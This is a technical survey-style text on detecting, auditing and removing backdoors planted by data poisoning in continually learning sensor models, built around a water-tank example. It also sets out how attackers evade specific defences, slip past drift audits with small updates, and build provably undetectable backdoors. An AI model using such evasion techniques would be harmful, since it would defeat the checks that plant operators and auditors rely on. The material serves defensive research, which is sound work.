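Filters on incoming data and robust aggregation are meant to keep poison out. Poison that gets past them may end up in a replay buffer, the model's parameters, or both. Defenders can then check the stored samples, search the model for hidden triggers, inspect each input as it arrives, or repair the model without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. Researchers designed most of these methods for image classifiers that train only once, and the methods tend to be less effective when a model keeps learning.

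### Checking the stored samples

A model with a backdoor often processes poisoned samples differently from genuine ones that have the same label. Two older methods look for this difference in the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons produce for each sample. Activation clustering divides the activations of all samples with one label into two groups. A group that is small or unusually tight is suspicious. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the samples furthest from the average along it. Neither method needs a separate clean dataset.

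Both need plenty of samples, and Tim and Kuniyilh warn that a replay buffer on an IoT device may hold too few to separate the groups reliably. A standard result about random data shows how sharp this limit can be. Suppose each of n samples has d activations that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a share p of the samples is poisoned, which shifts their activations by a distance s. When d and n are large, the direction of greatest variation reveals the shift only if

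p(1 − p)s² > √(d/n)

The method works when p(1 − p)s² is greater than √(d/n), where p is the share of poisoned samples, s is the shift they cause in the activations, d is the number of activations and n is the number of samples in the buffer. With 5 percent poison, a shift of 5 and 512 activations, the left side is 1.19. The right side is 0.51 for 2,000 samples, so the method works. For 500 samples it is 1.01, which is barely low enough. For 100 samples it is 2.26, and the direction the method finds is mostly noise, even though the share of poison is the same.

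A class-balanced buffer can instead make it hard to tell which samples are poisoned. In the earlier example, poisoned samples filled 25 of the 50 places reserved for a rare fault. That much poison is easy to detect, but the poisoned and clean halves are equally far from the average, so the method can't show which half to remove.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adapts clustering to a model that keeps learning. Its system adds a small module, called an expert, for each new task and freezes the older ones. Freezing an expert that has learned a backdoor would preserve the backdoor, so the system checks each task's data before training on it. It splits each class into two groups and treats the more tightly clustered one as suspicious, because samples that share a trigger tend to have similar representations in the network.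 It skips classes with fewer than ten samples. It also keeps a whole class if the smaller group makes up more than 35 percent of it and the class isn't unusually large.

An attacker could exploit both exceptions. Nine poisoned samples of an otherwise empty class would pass unchecked, and so would the half-poisoned fault class in the example. The check may also work better on photographs than on plant data. A tank that stands idle at night produces nearly identical readings, which could form the tighter group and look suspicious. The paper's proof that the check separates clean from poisoned samples assumes that the two form well-separated groups.

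Sensor data is also difficult to check because an attacker can poison only some of the sensors, and a check that scores a whole window of readings at once then mostly measures the clean ones. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 older defences to forecasting models and tested them against BackTime and other attacks. They measured the gap between the triggered forecast and the attacker's target, where a larger gap means a better defence. On a traffic dataset with 30 percent of the sensors poisoned, the spectral signatures defence raised the gap only from 14.2 to 15.2.

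Tim and Kuniyilh also suggest auditing the buffer before each reuse, for example by flagging samples that have an outsized influence on the model. They tested none of their suggestions. In a small buffer, the only genuine example of a rare fault would probably have an outsized influence too.

### Searching for a trigger

Trigger reconstruction needs only the model and some ordinary inputs. For each answer the model can give, the defender searches for the smallest change that pushes most inputs to that answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the change may resemble a planted trigger. A detector that outputs only "normal" or "abnormal" gives the defender just two changes to compare. The search could also miss a trigger such as night-time operation on the backup pump, because it isn't a small change to the readings. The defender must repeat the search after every update.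 In the forecasting tests, a defence based on this idea left the gap almost unchanged, at 14.4.

Input inspection tries to detect the trigger when it appears in an input. One method, STRIP, mixes each input with several others and flags it if the model's output hardly changes, since a strong trigger can control the output even after mixing. On the traffic data, STRIP did no better than guessing against BackTime. It also took 278 seconds to process 200 windows, compared with 2.5 seconds for the unprotected model. At 1.4 seconds per window, it could keep up with a tank that reports once a minute but not with one that reports every second.

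Guo and colleagues designed a latent task backdoor, which ties the trigger to neurons that later training rarely changes. They tested it against two defences, SentiNet and I-BAU. SentiNet finds the part of a picture that most influenced the model's answer and pastes it into other pictures. If the model then gives all of those pictures the same answer, the pasted part probably contains a trigger. I-BAU repairs the model by repeatedly searching for the small input change that does the most harm and then adjusting the model to resist that change.

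| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 percent | 83 percent |
| SentiNet | 89.5 percent | 81 percent |
| I-BAU | 88 percent | 79 percent |

SentiNet and I-BAU each reduced ordinary accuracy by more percentage points than they reduced the attack's success, but the attacker had prepared for both defences. To evade SentiNet, the attacker trained the model so that the influential part of a triggered picture resembled that of the clean picture. To evade I-BAU, the attacker reconstructed a possible trigger and trained the model to answer correctly when that trigger was present, so that the defence would have less to find.

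Guo and colleagues don't report how the defences perform against the attack without these additions, so the results don't show whether a persistent backdoor is harder to find than an ordinary one. The results also come from one network, one dataset, one learning method (LwF) and one type of trigger (a fixed patch).

The attack's success may depend heavily on the set-up. When Lin, Ye and colleagues ran it against four continual learners without a backdoor defence, it succeeded 9 to 25 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and at most 68 percent of the time on two harder datasets. Each figure comes from a single run and the learning methods differ from those in the original study, so this isn't a failed replication, but the attack evidently doesn't always reach a success rate near 90 percent.

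The defences fail here because they look for a compact trigger, a fixed wrong answer or a poisoned sample that differs as a whole from clean ones, and sensor data may contain none of these. Theorists have also proved that no practical test can find certain backdoors, but the failures here have simpler causes.

### Repairing the model

A defender can also try to weaken a possible backdoor without first finding it, most simply by fine-tuning the model on clean data. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that are rarely active on clean data, since some may respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the remaining network.

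Fine-tuning and fine-pruning both depend on data that the attacker hasn't touched. Obioma and colleagues counted a BackTime attack as successful when the forecast was closer to the attacker's target than to the true readings. This happened 80 percent of the time with the trigger and 15 percent without it. Fine-tuning the model's last layer on verified clean data reduced the triggered rate to 55 percent, and fine-pruning reduced it to 35 percent. With only the untrusted data, the rate was 78 percent after fine-tuning and 69 percent after fine-pruning. A plant's newest readings are also untrusted, because an attacker who still controls the tank's level sensor would be supplying some of the data for the repair.

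Pruning would probably miss the latent task backdoor, which uses neurons that are important for the model's ordinary work. Removing those neurons to eliminate the backdoor would also damage the model.

Unlearning is meant to reverse the effect of particular samples on the model. Tim and Kuniyilh note that it may require partial retraining. Engineers must also know which samples to unlearn, and after a year of updates the buffer may no longer hold them. Those samples also changed the parameters that every later update built on, so subtracting their original contribution wouldn't restore the model that clean data would have produced.

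The two authors also propose controlled forgetting, in which engineers occasionally reset part of the network or loosen the constraints that preserve old learning. In the earlier EWC example, with a penalty strength of 9, 59 percent of a parameter's distance to its new optimum would remain after five updates. With a strength of 1, each update covers half the remaining distance, so only 3 percent would remain. Loosening the penalty erases a backdoor faster, but it also erases any useful knowledge that the new data doesn't reinforce.

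### Backdoors that return after a repair

A low attack success rate after a repair doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that repaired models still contained features learned from the backdoor, and that attackers could reactivate them. *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes backdoors that are almost undetectable at first but become active after the owner fine-tunes the model, with a success rate of 94 percent in one test on ResNet18.

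A repaired model that still updates every week is a particular concern, because an attacker who still has access can poison it again. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), an attacker who poisoned 1 percent of the data needed 15 passes through the training data to plant a backdoor in a clean model, but only three to six to restore it in a repaired one.

How easily the backdoor returned depended heavily on the repair. After three passes with 0.1 percent poison, the backdoor's success rate reached 76 percent in a model repaired with a defence called anti-backdoor learning, but only 2 percent in one repaired with the paper's own method, a form of fine-tuning with large changes in the learning rate. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, from October 2026, reports a similar pattern in a model that describes pictures.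 Fifty poisoned samples were enough to restore a high success rate after two pruning-based repairs. The success rate rose much more slowly after the study's own repair, which removes the directions in the model's parameters that the backdoor uses.

These tests involve deliberate poisoning or fine-tuning of image and language models. They don't show how often a backdoor would return in a repaired sensor model during ordinary clean updates. Plant operators could check for this by repeating their backdoor tests on the day of the repair and after each of the next several updates.

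### The fault seen once in five years

A method that removes a backdoor can easily remove rare legitimate knowledge too. Both affect the model only under unusual conditions, are learned from few samples, and rely on neurons that ordinary data barely activates.

Suppose the tank's outlet valve once jammed half open for an hour, and a fault classifier learned to recognize the jam. Five years of one-minute windows contain about 2.6 million samples, of which 60 show the fault. If one neuron outputs 1 during the fault and 0 otherwise, it averages about 0.00002. A neuron that responds only to the attacker's trigger averages 0 on clean data. A rule that prunes the least active neurons will almost certainly remove both. The lost ability to detect the fault would also be hard to notice, since misclassifying all 60 windows lowers overall accuracy by only 0.002 percentage points.

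Repairs can make the model worse at recognizing rare faults. Engineers can reduce this damage by keeping verified recordings of those faults outside the ordinary buffer, using them in every repair and testing the model on them afterwards. If a fault such as a jammed valve has happened only once, the repaired model might recognize that recording but miss the fault the next time it happens.

Another approach is to make the model classify poisoned samples correctly, without trying to detect or remove them. Umer and Polikar, whose earlier work showed how to create false memories in continual learners, try this in *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024). Their defence needs no information about the attacker's target or the trigger's shape, size and location, and it doesn't depend on a particular continual-learning algorithm.

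Umer (2023), in a thesis also titled *Adversary Aware Continual Learning*, tested the defence on handwritten digits and small photographs, using learners that replay either stored or generated samples. He reported a considerable improvement in robustness. A defence that works without knowledge of the attacker is useful, but this doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who knows the defence. Also, unlike a pattern in a picture, an operating condition has no size or location.

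Lin, Ye and colleagues try to recover suspicious samples instead of discarding them. Their system first trains a new expert on the samples that passed the clustering check. Whichever expert is most confident then relabels each suspicious sample. The system compares how the sample would change the classifier with how a typical member of the new class would. If the two changes point in similar directions, the sample returns to the training data with its new label. On image data, the team reports better results than strong continual-learning baselines.

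This could recover a genuine sample from a familiar class, but it is less likely to recover samples of a new fault. If the check removes every sample of the jammed valve, no expert will have learned to recognize that fault. The system will either discard the samples or label them as the most similar known fault.

### Two defences built for forecasting

Nguyen, Liang and colleagues developed the TimeGuard defence after testing the 13 older ones. It trains the model mainly on data that seems trustworthy. It checks each sensor channel separately, so clean temperature signals don't mask a poisoned level signal. To choose the first trusted windows, it trains a helper model to predict earlier readings from later ones. Poisoned windows tend to be harder to predict backwards, because an attack teaches the forecaster that a certain future follows the trigger but doesn't create an equally good link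 in reverse.

TimeGuard also prioritizes windows that don't closely resemble many others, because an effective attack usually needs many similar examples. During training, it adds windows that are unusual but easy to predict, up to half of the data. This could be a problem in a plant, because TimeGuard might leave out both a pump that repeats the same cycle all day, which produces many similar windows, and a rare fault, which is hard to predict.

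Against BackTime on the traffic data, TimeGuard increased the gap between the forecast and the attacker's target from 14.2 to 39.3. The best older defence reached 22.4 and needed verified clean data. TimeGuard's error on ordinary inputs rose by 2.5 percent. It did less well on data from an electricity transformer, where the gap grew from 0.81 to 1.44 and the error on ordinary inputs rose by 14 percent. That rise contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that clean performance stays within 5 percent.

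Nguyen, Liang and colleagues also designed an attacker who knows how TimeGuard works. This attacker makes the poisoned windows less alike and easier to predict backwards. TimeGuard still doubled the gap, from 15.3 to 30.6, but protected the model less well than it did against ordinary BackTime.

The newer defence, SafeTime, comes from Obioma and colleagues' November 2026 paper. It examines the readings that follow a trigger instead of the trigger itself. A forecaster trained to minimize squared error learns the average of what follows each kind of input. For triggered inputs, this means that

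backdoored forecast − natural forecast = average change the attacker planted

Suppose the tank's level would naturally be 2.4 metres after a certain pattern, but the attacker falsifies three such stretches of data to end 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres lower. The model learns to predict the average of the falsified levels, 2.0 metres. The attacker can vary the individual changes, but if they average zero for a given triggered input, the model learns no backdoor for that input. The poisoned stretches therefore add up to a repeated pattern that a defender can look for.

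SafeTime first finds movements that are unusual for the time of day. It then checks whether their shapes recur more strongly, within one channel and across several, than readings taken at the same time on other days. If a channel looks suspicious, SafeTime replaces all of that channel's training targets with estimates calculated from the unflagged channels, so the trigger stays in the input data but is now followed by ordinary behaviour.

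In Obioma and colleagues' tests, SafeTime reduced BackTime's success rate from 80 to 14 percent, slightly below the rate without a trigger, while TimeGuard reduced it to 31 percent. Against an attack that inserts a varying delay between the trigger and the target, SafeTime reduced the success rate from 54 to 32 percent, but it was 55 percent with TimeGuard. TimeGuard may have missed the delayed targets because its similarity measure gives most weight to readings close to the start of the forecast. Obioma and colleagues developed SafeTime themselves, although they tested TimeGuard with its official code and published settings.

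SafeTime also reduced the error of ordinary forecasts by 8 percent on average under BackTime. However, it depends on having enough related sensors. On a clean weather dataset with 21 channels, it wrongly flagged eight, and the average error rose by 4.4 percent. In another weather test, it found all six poisoned channels but also flagged nine clean ones. That left six channels from which to reconstruct the other 15, and the error on ordinary inputs tripled.

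In the test against attackers who knew the defence, the one channel that SafeTime missed was enough for a working backdoor. When the attacker cleaned up the 95 other poisoned channels in that dataset, the trigger's added effect on the missed channel was 0.54 before the defence and 0.50 after it. SafeTime also missed an attack on a single traffic sensor with few poisoned stretches and a small trigger, although that backdoor was much weaker. It caught other attacks on single channels, but these exceptions matter for a plant, where an attacker may control only one sensor and need only that one.

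Both teams trained each forecaster from scratch on a fixed set of data. In a model that keeps learning, cleaning the new data wouldn't remove a backdoor already in the parameters. TimeGuard might even favour poisoned windows, because a backdoored model would predict them easily. SafeTime needs at least three unusual events for each test, so an attacker who poisons one stretch per update could escape detection if the plant checks each update's data separately. Running the check on the full history would help, if the plant still has it.

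### What an edge gateway can run

Tim and Kuniyilh list limited memory, weak processors, intermittent connections and scarce labels among the constraints on IoT defences, but give no hardware figures. Storage may be the least restrictive of these constraints for sensor data. A window of 60 readings from each of 51 signals, the number in the SWaT water-treatment dataset, takes up about 12 kilobytes at four bytes per reading. A buffer of 500 windows needs about 6 megabytes, and one of 50,000 needs about 600 megabytes. Many gateways could therefore keep enough samples for clustering, although a microcontroller inside a sensor could not.

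Computing time is a bigger constraint. The table shows what the tests reported.

| Defence | Data it needs | Reported cost | Attacker who knows the defence | Later updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP on traffic data | The incoming window and others to mix with it | 1.4 seconds per window | Not tested | Not tested |
| SentiNet on images | The incoming picture and others for comparison | Not reported | Attack succeeded 89.5 percent of the time | Average over five tasks |
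| I-BAU on images | Data for repairing the model | Not reported | Attack succeeded 88 percent of the time | Average over five tasks |
| Fine-tuning and fine-pruning on sensor data | Verified clean readings | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested; image models were easier to poison again |
| TimeGuard | The full training series | 58 percent more training time | Weaker, but still doubled the gap | Not tested |
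| SafeTime | The full training series, with a daily cycle and related sensors | 75 to 796 seconds on one processor core, with 5 gigabytes of memory | One of 352 channels escaped | Not tested |

A gateway with four processor cores, 4 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor couldn't provide the memory set aside in the SafeTime tests, though a plant with 20 sensors would probably need less than a road network with 358. SafeTime runs once per training series, so a slower processor could do the job overnight. In the same comparison, TimeGuard added 5 to 15 minutes of work on a data-centre graphics processor for each model it protected, so it belongs on the server that does the training.

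Verified clean data may be harder to get than a faster computer. Removing most of BadTime's backdoor required fine-tuning on half of the original training data. For a model trained on a year of readings, a defender would need six months of data checked against evidence the attacker couldn't alter.

Defences that need no clean data can still raise false alarms that people have to investigate. Excluding the weather dataset, SafeTime wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of clean channels. At that rate, a plant with 50 sensors and 36 updates a year would get about 12 false flags annually, which its engineers could investigate. At the rate for the weather data, the plant would get almost 700.

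## Auditing years of updates

If the tank's detector misses an overflow in its fifth year, after 260 weekly updates, auditors must determine which data and updates produced its current behaviour, and whether the plant can find and undo a harmful update. Cleaning only the latest batch of data may miss the cause, which could be years old.

Published experiments offer little guidance on how far back to audit. In the 19 studies of distributed backdoors that Lian and colleagues reviewed, the longest stated attacker-free period was 120 federated rounds. If a group of plants ran 100 rounds for each weekly update, 120 rounds would cover just over a week.

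### False alarms and small changes

Suppose the plant tests every update, and the test wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is

1 − 0.99^260 ≈ 0.93

The expected number of false alarms is 2.6, which is tolerable for one tank. A company with 1,000 such devices would get about 2,600, or ten a week. If each takes half a day to investigate, that is a full-time job for one engineer.

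If the company acted only when a second, independent check with the same error rate agreed with the first, the 2,600 would fall to 26. The company would also miss more attacks. If each check catches 90 percent of harmful updates, both will flag only 81 percent of them.

The company could instead raise the alarm threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm at one device to 1 percent over five years, each weekly check can raise a false alarm only about once in 26,000 times. Suppose the check replays fixed recordings and measures how far the predicted level has dropped since the previous version. Harmless changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The threshold then has to rise from 2.3 to about 4 centimetres. An attacker who lowers the prediction by half a centimetre a week has more than a 90 percent chance of passing all 260 checks, by which time the prediction is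 1.3 metres lower.

### Adding up the changes

A cumulative test catches this by carrying each week's change forward. The standard version, known as CUSUM, keeps a running sum S:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − k)

Here x is the week's drop in the prediction and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose k is 0.25 centimetres and the alarm sounds when S passes 15 centimetres. By a standard approximation, the chance of a false alarm over five years is again about 1 percent. The attack adds a net 0.25 centimetres a week to S on average, so the alarm sounds after roughly 60 weeks, when the prediction has moved 30 centimetres instead of 1.3 metres. An attacker who moves the prediction 0.1 centimetres a week would usually escape detection, but would move it only 26 centimetres in five years.

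Engineers can also compare every version with a fixed reference model rather than the previous version. Random changes partly cancel, so after 100 updates they typically add up to 10 centimetres, while the attacker's steady half-centimetre changes add up to 50. If the plant replaces the reference every year, it should keep the old ones too, because each new reference may already include some of the attacker's changes.

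Both methods also respond to a sensor that ages steadily in one direction, so confirming an alarm still requires evidence from outside the suspect readings. Both also depend on the recordings, and if a backdoor's trigger is missing from them, the sum stays at zero.

Comparing parameters avoids that dependence. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents proofs that an updated model differs from a trusted base by no more than a declared limit, without revealing the updated model's parameters. The limit can apply to the overall size of the change, the number of parameters changed, or the number of independent directions in which they moved. If each update may move the model one unit from the previous version, 260 updates can move it 260 units from the base, whereas a five-unit limit measured from the base keeps it within five units after any number of updates. But a small change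 in the parameters can still be harmful, and some attackers deliberately keep their updates small.

### What an audit would need on file

To find the cause of a behaviour, investigators must be able to rerun an old update without the suspect data and see what happens. The table lists what they would need for the water tank, assuming six signals recorded once a minute, a network with 100,000 parameters and a replay buffer of 500 windows.

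| Record | Use in an investigation | Storage over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, with their source and time | Tracing a suspect sample to a sensor | 84 megabytes |
| Replay contents, as lists of sample numbers | Finding updates that reused an old sample | 1 megabyte |
| Training code and software libraries | Rerunning an update | 40 gigabytes, for 20 versions of 2 gigabytes each |
| Random seeds and training settings | Reproducing the starting values and the order of the samples | Under 1 megabyte |
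| Parent model and the state of its training | Starting the rerun from the right place | 310 megabytes |
| Compiled version for each device | Testing the model that actually ran | 260 megabytes |

Apart from the software, which many tanks can share, this comes to about two-thirds of a gigabyte. Salish and Kuniyilh write that IoT systems rarely keep their full history because resources are limited, and that this makes it extremely difficult to detect a backdoor afterwards, but they don't test the claim. For a slow process like the tank, the device's memory would be the limit, since a server could hold the records of 1,000 tanks on a single disk. But a fast vibration sensor that takes 10,000 two-byte readings a second produces 3.2 terabytes in five years, and a plant may well keep only summaries of them.

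Lineage, the record of each model's training data and parent model, narrows the search for bad data more than the search for bad models. If the level sensor gave false readings in week 100, lineage shows which updates used them, either directly or through the replay buffer. But every version from week 100 to week 260 either used the false readings or descends from a model that did, so all 161 are suspect.

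### What signatures and logs prove

Records help only if an intruder can't rewrite them. A digital signature is a short number that a sender computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing the file makes the check fail. If a gateway signs its model updates, the server can tell that an update came from a holder of that gateway's key and that nobody has altered it since.

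A tamper-evident log protects the order of events by including in each entry a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it. Altering entry 40 breaks the match with the fingerprint stored in entry 41. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute every later fingerprint, so the plant should regularly store a copy of the newest one with someone outside the plant.

Neither signatures nor the log show that an update is harmless. An attacker who has taken over a gateway can sign a backdoored update with the genuine key, and a sensor with a built-in signing chip will sign false readings as well as true ones. The log also lacks any event that nobody entered. Once investigators have identified a bad update, they can still use its signature to find everything else signed with the same key.

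### Proofs of training

A signed log records what the trainer claims to have done. If a vendor does the training, the plant's operator may want evidence that the claim is true.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was carried out correctly without revealing the private data in it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that applies this idea to training. The vendor first commits to its dataset and model by publishing fingerprints that prevent later changes. It then proves that training on that dataset produced that model, and auditors can later request further checks on both.

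Such proofs take much longer to produce than to check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for a language model with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a step took about 17 seconds to prove and 8 milliseconds to check on a laptop.

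Proof time looks like less of an obstacle for industrial sensors, whose models can be much smaller. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) dismiss these proofs as usually too slow, citing a method that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 1,000 training steps a week for the tank's detector would take at most 17 minutes, and probably less because the detector is 100 times smaller than that model.

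Liu and Sharma's own method is much faster because it proves less. At each training step, it records fingerprints of the data and of the parameters before and after the step in a signed chain. It then replays a random selection of steps to check that training on the recorded data produces parameters that match the next fingerprint. On a language model with two billion parameters, the method added at most 19 percent to the training time and 11 percent to the memory use.

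Random replay is best at catching a trainer who cheats often. If the checker replays 1 percent of the steps, 300 false steps have only a 5 percent chance of all escaping, but a single false step has a 99 percent chance of escaping. The tank's model is small enough that the plant could replay every step. The method works only if the trainer can't tamper with the recording program, even though it runs on the trainer's own computer.

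An auditor can use the resulting record to check whether a sample was used in training. This would help if a plant's operators discovered in November that its level sensor had been compromised in March. The record would not have raised suspicion in March, because every proof is valid as long as the software trains exactly as declared, even if the sensor reports a false level.

Xia and colleagues also describe a proof that a saved model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. The computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps, which is an advantage after 260 updates. But a backdoored model also scores well unless the auditor's inputs happen to include the trigger.

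### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even an auditor who can see every parameter can't always tell whether a model has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for cases where the trainer is malicious, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as most experts believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a way to hide a signature checker inside any classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's normal answer if the signature is valid. Signing requires a secret key that only the attacker has, so nobody else can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that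 are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers auditors who can only query the model, since those who read its parameters might notice the checker.

The team also proved that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that further gradient-based training leaves it unchanged. A plant that retrains weekly would soon notice a detector that never adapts. An attacker might protect only the signature checker and let the rest of the network learn, which would be harder to spot.

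The second construction withstands an auditor who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer that classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

In honest training, a random number generator produces the lists of numbers g₁, g₂ and so on, which then stay fixed. The software learns only the weights w. The attacker chooses the g's so that adding a secret pattern to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, if two cosines equal 0.8 and −0.3 and their weights are 1 and 2, the total is 0.2. Adding the secret pattern changes the total to −0.2, which flips the classification.

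The attacker's numbers look random, and telling them apart from honestly generated ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices) that underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A second version of the attack, for networks with a more common type of neuron, relies on the assumption that a different problem is hard.

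This attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor would therefore accept the proof of training, and would also accept an accurate record of the seed if the attacker could choose the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues write that to close this gap, the auditor would have to supply the random numbers, the trainer would have to prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, would have to generate them together.

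### How far the theory reaches

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the backdoor constructions that someone with the parameters cannot detect cover only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that the backdoor in the cosine network is weak, because someone without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

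Bogdanov and colleagues extend the theory to deeper networks and to auditors with unlimited computing power. Their networks begin with a frozen random layer that compresses n inputs to m numbers, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The secret pattern changes an input substantially while barely changing the output. An attacker might want such a pattern to make an overflow look normal, but the theorem doesn't establish that the altered readings would be physically plausible.

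The size of the network also matters. The backdoored and honest models can differ statistically by about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the tank's detector compressed a window of 360 numbers to 36, the difference would be about √(36/360), or 0.32, which is too large to guarantee that an auditor would find nothing.

An attacker who only poisons data is in a much weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attacker can plant only a rule that ordinary training can learn from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. In tests on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance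 when it was cryptographically hard.

The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger to use this result, which limits its practical value. Kaneko notes that having the model's parameters doesn't provide them, though an investigation after an incident might. A plant that has seen one strange overflow has only one example, while the attacker may have used hundreds. The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker optimizes using knowledge of the trigger rule, and many of the trigger generators in the sensor experiments optimize inputs this way.

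For ordinary sensor models, the theory matters most when an outsider trains the model. A vendor could choose the random weights or build in a signature checker, and a clean scan can't rule that out. Someone who tampers with a level sensor can't do either, so these theorems don't prove that their backdoor is impossible to find, though it may still be very hard to find in practice.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

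*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without first detecting it to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see. The idea is to work out the answer to a suspicious input from the model's responses to random inputs, where the attacker has little influence, instead of relying on its response to the suspicious input itself.

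Suppose a model predicts how far the tank's level rises while the pump runs with the outlet shut. The true rise is 5 centimetres a minute, but a backdoor makes the model predict 0 for a run of exactly seven minutes. The defender queries the model for two and five minutes, gets 10 and 25 centimetres, and extends a straight line through those predictions to get 35 centimetres at seven minutes. Repeating this with other random pairs and taking the median removes the effect of an occasional bad prediction.

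The method needs no new training data and works even on a backdoor that no test could detect, but the correct answers must follow a simple pattern that the defender knows in advance, such as a nearly straight line or a polynomial. The method also assumes that the attacker can control the model but not the real data. The basic version for straight lines further assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a region, which is rare in plant data.

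The method also magnifies ordinary errors. To guarantee an answer within a given tolerance, the basic version needs the errors in most of the model's predictions to be 20n times smaller than that tolerance, where n is the number of inputs. For a window of 360 numbers and a tolerance of 30 centimetres, those errors could be no larger than about 0.04 millimetres. A second version magnifies errors less when the noise in the real data is benign. But if the relation is as simple as the tank's, engineers can calculate the answer from the flow meters and don't need to correct the model's predictions.

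### Rolling back, retraining and reconstructing

Once investigators find or suspect a harmful update, the plant has to return to a model it can trust. The table compares the main options.

| Option | What the plant must have kept | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Saved models, and a reliable date for the attack | All adaptation since that version |
| Retrain from trusted data | Enough readings verified by independent evidence | Rare events recorded during the suspect period |
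| Reconstruct from stored updates (FedRecover) | Every shared model and every client's updates, and a list of malicious clients | Contributions from clients wrongly listed as malicious |

Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest fix. If investigators know the trigger, they can test the middle one of the 260 saved versions, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, finding the first affected version in at most nine tests. This assumes that the backdoor never faded and came back. Without the trigger or a date, they have to guess how far back to go. A cautious guess of two years would remove what the detector learned about a replacement pump and two summers of high demand, and the detector might then raise so many false alarms that operators ignored it.

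Retraining from scratch on clean data removes the backdoor. For the tank's small detector, this takes very little computation, but getting clean data is difficult. If an attacker controlled the only level sensor for six months, the plant has no trustworthy level readings for that period. Discarding all the data from those months could also remove the only recording of a jammed valve.

In federated learning, retraining also means asking every remaining client to repeat its work. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, designed a method to avoid most of that. The server stores every shared model and every client's updates during normal training. After someone identifies the malicious clients, it restarts training without them and estimates what each honest client would have sent:

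estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered model − original model)

H describes how quickly the client's update changes as the model changes. Suppose a client originally reported an update of 4 when a parameter was 3, and H is 2. If the parameter is 2 in the recovered model in the same round, the estimated update is 4 + 2 × (2 − 3) = 2. Replaying the stored updates without this correction gave models that did little better than guessing.

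The server approximates H from earlier rounds, so errors build up. To limit them, it requests real updates from clients in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. It also requests them whenever an estimate looks abnormally large. In a test on handwritten digits with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the attack success rate fell from 100 to 1 percent, the same as after full retraining, and clients did 88 percent less work on average. The method also performed well on motion data from 30 people's smartphones, the closest of the four datasets to industrial sensing.

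Storing the history can take a lot of space. If ten plants share the 100,000-parameter detector and run 100 rounds a week, five years of models and updates would take about 114 gigabytes. With 1,000 devices instead of ten plants, the total would be about 10 terabytes. FedRecover also needs each client's individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. *PDLRecover* (2025) reconstructs the shared model without revealing those updates, but it still depends on stored history and leaves reducing that dependence to future work.

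The FedRecover tests kept each client's dataset fixed, so they don't cover a problem that arises when a plant keeps learning. When the server requests a real update to correct a round from two years ago, the client needs the readings it had then. A gateway that deletes old data can only compute the update from newer readings, which may describe a different pump or season.

A recovery method that saves work for the clients can still take longer than full retraining. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared recovery methods on handwritten digits, with six of the 20 clients malicious. FedRecover took 744 seconds and its model was 90.4 percent accurate on ordinary images, compared with 406 seconds and 97.8 percent for full retraining.

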